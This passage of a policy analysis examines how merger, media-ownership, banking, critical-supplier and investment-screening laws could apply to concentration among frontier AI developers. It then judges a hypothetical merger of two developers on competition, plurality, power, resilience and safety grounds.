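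In the EU, only the Commission judges the effect of large mergers on competition, but Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation lets member countries protect other interests. These are public security, media plurality, prudential rules (those that keep financial firms sound), and any other legitimate interest the Commission accepts. A country whose law treated AI assistants as media might therefore block a merger that the Commission had approved, as long as its measures were proportionate and did not discriminate.

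The United States bars a company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of households with a television, whether or not those households watch them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) counts UHF stations at half their reach because they once had weaker signals, although digital broadcasting has removed that disadvantage. In March 2026 the FCC waived the cap to let Nexstar buy Tegna, even though their stations together reached about 80% of households without the UHF discount. Congress wrote the 39% figure into law in 2004, and lawyers disagree about whether the FCC may waive it.

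A cap on reach would not work for AI, because almost anyone with an internet connection can open any developer's chatbot. A law to protect plurality would have to measure what people use, and would need a way to update that measure, or it might become outdated as the UHF discount did.

### Systemic risk and critical suppliers

Two American banking laws limit size to protect the financial system. Under a 1994 law, a bank generally cannot buy a bank in another state if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's insured deposits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars a financial company from a merger that would give it more than 10% of all financial companies' liabilities. Liabilities are what a company owes, so they give some idea of how much others could lose if it failed. For AI, the closest equivalent would be the amount of essential work that depends on a developer, which nobody measures.

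Both caps restrict mergers but not growth from winning customers, and both make exceptions for failing banks. In 2023 JPMorgan Chase, which already held more than 10% of deposits, bought the failed bank First Republic. A similar cap for AI might therefore not apply in a crash, when the danger of rapid concentration would be greatest.

European and British regulators supervise critical technology suppliers without limiting their size. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial regulators designate suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. They can inspect those suppliers and recommend changes, and national authorities can ultimately tell a bank to stop using one. Regulators designated the first 19 suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. They could add either company if banks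 came to depend on it directly.

Britain's rules for critical suppliers took effect in January 2025, and the Treasury decides which suppliers they cover. A year later it had designated none, and Parliament's Treasury Committee complained. In both places, the rules protect only the financial sector, so a hospital or tax office that relied on the same model would get no direct protection.

### Investment screening

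Governments also review investments for threats to national security. In the United States, CFIUS, a committee of government agencies, examines foreign purchases and some minority investments in sensitive technology, and the president can block them. Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires both British and foreign buyers of more than 25% of certain AI companies to notify the government, whatever the company's sales. EU countries run their own screening under a common framework. A revised framework will apply from January 2028, and outright prohibitions remain rare, according to National Law Review.

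Foreign investment screening can catch purchases of start-ups that are too small for merger review, but it can also increase concentration. If the American government stops a struggling developer from selling itself to a foreign company, a domestic rival may be the only buyer left.

### What could reach a frontier developer today

| Harm | Existing law | Could it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| Market power from a merger | American, EU and British merger control | Yes, if an authority has jurisdiction over the deal |
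| Market power from growth | Rules against monopolisation and abuse; British market investigations | Yes, but American and EU law require exclusionary or abusive conduct |
| Control of a digital gateway | EU Digital Markets Act; British strategic market status | Possibly for chatbots in the EU; more broadly in Britain |
| Loss of plurality | Media ownership rules | Only if a media company is involved; Britain could add AI by order |
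| Systemic risk | American 10% caps | No |
| Dependence on a supplier | EU and British supervision of critical suppliers | Yes, for services to financial firms, after designation |
| Threats to national security | Investment screening | Yes, when someone buys a stake |

None of these laws caps the share of a frontier developer that grows without mergers, or limits how far ahead its models may be. Either rule would need new legislation. Forethought's proposal to make the leader sell older models to its rivals would probably need it too, since merger and abuse law apply to particular deals or conduct.

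### Choosing what share to cap

Before measuring shares, an authority has to decide which products compete. One common test is whether a company that controlled every product in a proposed market could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If t is the price rise and m is the profit margin on each sale, both as fractions of the original price, the rise stops being profitable once the share of sales lost exceeds:

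t/(t + m)

With a 45% margin, a 5% price rise becomes unprofitable if it loses more than 10% of sales. So if such a rise for closed frontier models would send more than 10% of their sales to open-weight models, the market has to include open-weight models too. Customers would probably switch for routine work but not for the hardest tasks, so there could be two markets, with a developer dominant in only one of them.

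The choice of measure matters just as much. No provider had more than 19% of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, so a 30% cap on usage there would have restricted no one. Anthropic would have exceeded a 30% cap on revenue in the third quarter unless developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI together earned more than about $29.6 billion. On the lowest estimate of Anthropic's revenue, which leaves out sales through cloud partners, those developers would have had to earn only about $10.5 billion to keep Anthropic under the cap. A company could therefore fall below a cap by changing how it accounts for its sales.

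Some harms call for a measure other than revenue. A plurality rule might count how many people get political information from each developer's models. A law against exclusive capabilities would have to cover unreleased models, perhaps by limiting computing power. But officials would have to decide whether chips Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI count towards Anthropic's share or SpaceXAI's. They could count chips by renter to measure who can train large models, or by owner to measure who can cut others off.

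### Developers in other countries

A country can apply its merger law to foreign companies that sell there. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US had approved the deal. The EU can do this because few large companies are willing to give up the European market. A smaller country has less influence, and a developer might withdraw its models from that country instead of obeying an order to sell part of its business.

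The EU's rules for critical suppliers partly address this problem. Once regulators designate a supplier from outside the EU as critical, financial firms can keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. The subsidiary gives regulators a company to question and inspect, but the models and the people who train them can stay abroad.

A government outside China can also ban companies from using a Chinese developer's model, but it cannot limit the developer's growth at home. If the United States capped the size of its own developers, it would still need an agreement with China to limit the size of Chinese ones.

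## How would each ground judge a merger of two leading developers?

Most laws against concentration deal with one kind of harm, but a single merger can affect prices, political influence, the balance of power, reliability and safety. A hypothetical case shows how far judgments on these different grounds can differ. Five developers, A to E, hold 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5% of sales, which gives an HHI of 2,650. If C and D merged, they would hold 30% of sales, and the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points to 3,050.

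Suppose also that all five developers have different owners and rent computing power from different cloud companies. C and D are both financially healthy, and D's model has an unusual political outlook. A's best model is several months ahead, and neither C nor D could detect or resist an attack that used it, though together they might.

### Five verdicts on one merger

American agencies would presume that the merger harms competition. The market would have counted as highly concentrated even under the earlier mark of 2,500, which Linklaters' *Out Over Their Skis?* compares with the present 1,800. C and D could reply that the figures leave out open-weight models. If many small suppliers of such models have a share w of all sales, the HHI after the merger is about:

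3,050 × (1 − w)²

This is below 1,800 once w exceeds about 23%. An authority would therefore need separate records, for routine and difficult work, of what customers switched to when prices rose or they were dissatisfied with a model.

It would also need to know how closely C and D compete. If C raises its price and the customers it loses spread across the other four developers in proportion to their size, 12.5% of them go to D. The merged company would keep the profit on those customers. With a 45% margin, this gives C the same incentive to raise prices as a cost increase equal to 5.6% of its price. For D the figure is 10%, because more of its lost customers would go to C. Both figures halve if half of the departing customers choose open-weight models instead.

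Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a high HHI may only mean that efficient firms have won more customers. That can't explain the 400 points here, because C would be buying its extra share. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* objects more broadly that counting firms is misleading because innovation shapes markets rather than the reverse. But Barbini and Renié (2026), writing for a European consumer group in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, say that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups. A particular merger may differ from the average, but the average is a reason to ask C and D what they could invent together that neither could alone.

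For plurality, the authority would check who can change each model's instructions and training, and compare the models' answers on a range of political issues. If H is the HHI as a fraction of one and users divide as sales do, the formula for the models' combined pull on public opinion becomes:

σ² × [H + (1 − H) × ρ]

If the models' political leanings are unrelated (ρ = 0) and C replaces D's model with its own, the variance rises by 15%. At the correlation of 0.77 found in the Swedish study, it rises by only about 1%. Both figures assume that all models are equally similar, so they understate the effect of losing D's unusual model. Even if C kept that model, one owner could steer 30% of users.

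The merger's effect on power depends on whether C and D can already act as checks. Suppose, as before, that each developer has a 10% chance of being willing to help someone seize power, and that one willing developer is enough. If A, B and E can each stop an attempt half the time when they are unwilling to help, and C and D never can, the attempt succeeds 9.3% of the time. If merging let C and D stop it half the time too, the risk would fall to 5.0%. But if each could already do so alone, merging would raise the risk from 3.2% to 5.0%. To keep the risk at 3.2%, the merged company would have to stop an attempt 77.5% of the time when unwilling to help. Officials couldn't tell from sales figures which case applies, so they would have to test the developers' unreleased models, especially at cyberattack and defence.

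To judge the merger on resilience, suppose each of the five developers could serve 30% more customers than it has now. If C failed, the other four could take over all its customers, but if the merged company failed, the remaining three could meet only 91% of total demand. Economists call a supplier pivotal when the others cannot meet demand without it. A and B are already pivotal, and the merger would create a third pivotal supplier. A&O Shearman's *EU Merger Control Reimagined* reports that draft European guidelines would let the Commission treat a change in pivotality as a sign of increased market power, so the same capacity figures would also be useful for judging competition.

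The authority should also compare how the two models were trained and which wrong answers they share. If both were built from the same open-weight model, they may already make many of the same mistakes, and the merger would reduce variety less.

The effect on safety is the hardest to predict. In Gan's baseline, going from five developers to four changes nothing. If each developer instead adds its own hazard, the threshold rises from about 7.5% a month to about 8.0%, so the remaining developers would race slightly harder, although total risk would still fall.

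Neither calculation combines the merging companies' computing power, as a real merger would. If computing power is proportional to sales, C gains 50%. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, that shortens an 18-month race to about 15.8 months if C devotes the same share of its computing power to research. A might respond by cutting its precautions. However, in one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a developer that is behind races to catch up while the leader can pause. The authority could look at what A did when rivals came close before, for instance whether it shortened its tests.

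### Changing one fact at a time

The table gives a verdict for each ground, first for the original case and then with one fact changed.

| Fact changed | Competition | Plurality | Power | Resilience | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Against | Against | For | Against | Unclear |
| D is about to fail and has no other buyer | For | For, if C keeps D's model | For | For | Weakly against |
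| C and D already use the same cloud | Against | Against | For | Weakly against | Unclear |
| A buys D instead | Strongly against | Against | Against | Against | Weakly for |
| C and D promise to pool safety research | Against | Against | For | Against | Weakly for |

If D closed and its customers moved to the other four developers in proportion to their size, the HHI would be about 3,150, slightly higher than if C bought D. If E bought D, it would be only 2,750. The competition ground therefore supports C's purchase only if D would otherwise close and no less harmful buyer exists. The authority should examine D's cash, debts and attempts to find other buyers.

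Blocking the purchase may not stop C from getting D's technology and staff. Mint reports that Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay the chip start-up Groq $20 billion for a "non-exclusive" licence, and that some of Groq's executives moved to Nvidia. C could propose a similar deal to D. The government could instead keep D open by taking a stake in it. Sharma objects in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that public stakes in AI companies weaken market discipline and inflate the bubble further. A temporary loan to keep D's service running would give customers time to leave, with less harm to market discipline and less inflation of the bubble.

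On safety grounds, it might be better to let D shut down, because this would remove one developer from the race without giving all of D's resources to C. The advantage would be small if A and B hired D's researchers and took over its chips.

If C and D already share a cloud, one fault there can cut off 30% of customers whether or not they merge. The merger would still remove some protection, because a faulty update or a government order aimed at one company would affect both models. The verdict on power could also change if the cloud company owned part of A, since the cloud company could cut off the company that was supposed to keep A in check.

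If A buys D, the HHI rises by 700 points to 3,350 and A has 45% of sales. That large a rise in concentration would be reason enough to object. The European Commission might also argue, as it did in the Booking case, that the purchase would entrench A. According to Mondaq, the court accepted that argument for a market with strong network effects, high barriers to entry and a dominant firm far ahead. The Commission would first have to show that A was dominant, which would be hard with 35% of sales before the purchase.

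If A bought D instead, D's computing power would let A finish Gan's 18-month race about 1.4 months sooner. The longer lead would make A harder to resist, but it would help safety only if A spent the time on tests. The authority would have to find out whether A had used its earlier leads for testing.

A promise to pool safety research could make the merger safer, but by less than it first appears. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive for all three developers would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if they kept the same pace. But they speed up in response, so the chance falls only to 66%. C and D's pooled research would probably reduce the risk by less, because their rivals would benefit only from what they published. UChicago Harris (2026) is more hopeful. It describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a company that credibly commits to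 more safety and a slower pace leads its competitors to slow down too. To have that effect, C and D would have to promise slower development as well as joint research, and let outsiders check that they kept the promise.

They could also pool safety research without merging. In February 2026 the American antitrust agencies began an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Its subjects include information and data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Cooperation can also be dangerous, because shared computing power and data can speed up capability research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges cooperation deals and charges a fee equal to the extra risk from faster progress. The fee is hard to set because it requires estimating how much risk each deal adds.

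### Matching harms to remedies

A remedy fits if it changes the feature of the industry that causes the harm. A less burdensome alternative may give most of the protection without restricting who may own a developer.

| Ground | Harm | Feature that matters | Fitting remedy | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Higher prices and less innovation | Close substitutes and easy entry | Block the merger or require a sale to another buyer | Rights to switch and fair access to models |
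| Plurality | One owner steers more of public debate | Separate control and different outlooks | Keep one model under an independent owner | Published instructions and political audits |
| Power | A small group gains decisive AI | The leader's advantage and rivals able to resist | Block a deal that creates a decisive lead | Checks on who can instruct AI, and audits for hidden loyalties |
| Resilience | Many users lose service or make the same error | Separate infrastructure and training, with spare capacity | Require separate systems and reserve capacity | Tested backups, including an open-weight model |
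| Safety | Haste causes a disaster that harms everyone | Close rivals and the reward for being first | A common rule on pace | Inspections that make pauses visible |

Remedies can also conflict. If the authority made C sell D's data centres to another company, resilience might improve, but the merged company would have less computing power with which to check A. Keeping D's model under an independent owner would protect plurality but would remove much of what C wanted to buy. The authority should therefore reassess the merger with all the proposed conditions included.

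### When the verdicts conflict

Adding up the verdicts in the table would give a small price rise the same weight as a catastrophe. The authority should first ask whether a condition or a less drastic alternative would remove the conflict. If C and D can get the same safety benefit from joint research as separate companies, that benefit shouldn't count in favour of their merger.

For what remains, the authority has to compare the costs of its possible mistakes. Suppose that wrongly approving a merger costs the public L_a, and wrongly blocking one costs L_b. Blocking is the better choice if the chance that the merger is harmful exceeds:

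L_b/(L_a + L_b)

Suppose wrongly blocking a merger and wrongly allowing one each cost $2 billion a year. The companies can apply again after a year, but a completed merger takes five years to undo. Wrongly blocking the merger then costs $2 billion in total (L_b) and wrongly allowing it costs $10 billion (L_a), so a 17% chance of harm is enough to justify blocking it. If the authority could undo the merger in one year, the threshold would be 50%.

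This calculation works poorly if blocking the merger is as hard to reverse as approving it. If D runs out of money next month, its customers and staff won't wait a year for another application. A wrong refusal could then do as much harm as a wrong approval, so evidence about D's finances deserves close attention.

A severe harm should carry great weight only if the authority has some idea whether the merger makes it more or less likely. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the merger lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a 45% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected benefit is a reduction in risk of only a tenth of a percentage point. That could still outweigh everything else if the catastrophe were large enough, but swapping the two probabilities would turn it into an equally large expected harm. The authority should do more to find out how A would respond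 before letting such an uncertain estimate decide the case.

In the Booking case, the European court found material errors in the Commission's market-share calculation but upheld the decision because the other evidence was strong enough. According to Mondaq, the companies' internal documents weighed heavily, while an economic study prepared for the review counted for less. For C and D, an old email about which rival they feared most might similarly be more reliable than a safety forecast written to win approval.

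Competition law is beginning to address such conflicts more openly. In April 2026 the European Commission published draft merger guidelines under which it would consider resilience and security of supply, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Proposes Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026). Weil's *Scale On Up* says the draft calls for re-examining how to balance a merger's different effects. The Commission would have to substantiate the harm, and the companies would have to substantiate the benefit, according to Chambers' *Draft Merger Guidelines Out*. This would probably favour blocking the merger in the original case, since the harm to competition is easier to document than the benefit to the balance of power. The Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of the year, according to Koenig's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* (2026).

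The conflict arose in an earlier steel case, when the Commission prohibited a joint venture between Tata and ThyssenKrupp that A&O Shearman argues would have made European steel supply more resilient. The new guidelines would give the companies a clearer way to make that argument. They would still have to prove it, and a larger company doesn't make supply more resilient if all its factories depend on the same input.

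No single European authority would judge all five grounds, because member states can protect interests such as media plurality themselves. Loyens & Loeff's *A New Playbook for EU Merger Control* says the European Commission's draft guidelines mention vital services as another such interest. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* adds that member states may not use these measures to disguise protection of national economic interests. A government might treat loss of control over AI as a matter of public security, but it would need experts who could examine the developers' plans. Without them, the merger's effects on safety could go unexamined while several authorities studied its effects on prices and political influence.

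If C promised to keep D's model and A then bought D instead, power and safety would still conflict. A common rule on pace could provide much of the purchase's safety benefit without making A stronger, and a decisive lead might be impossible to reverse. The authority should therefore block A's purchase unless it has strong evidence that the lead would stay small, or that no common rule is possible and the danger from racing is very high.

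Refusing the merger of C and D is the better starting point because the case for approval depends on an untested claim that together they could act as a check on A. If tests of their unreleased models supported that claim, the authority could approve the merger on condition that C and D kept separate staff, models and data centres for the first year, apart from agreed joint work on defence. It could then compare the results with what the companies had promised while it was still practical to separate them.
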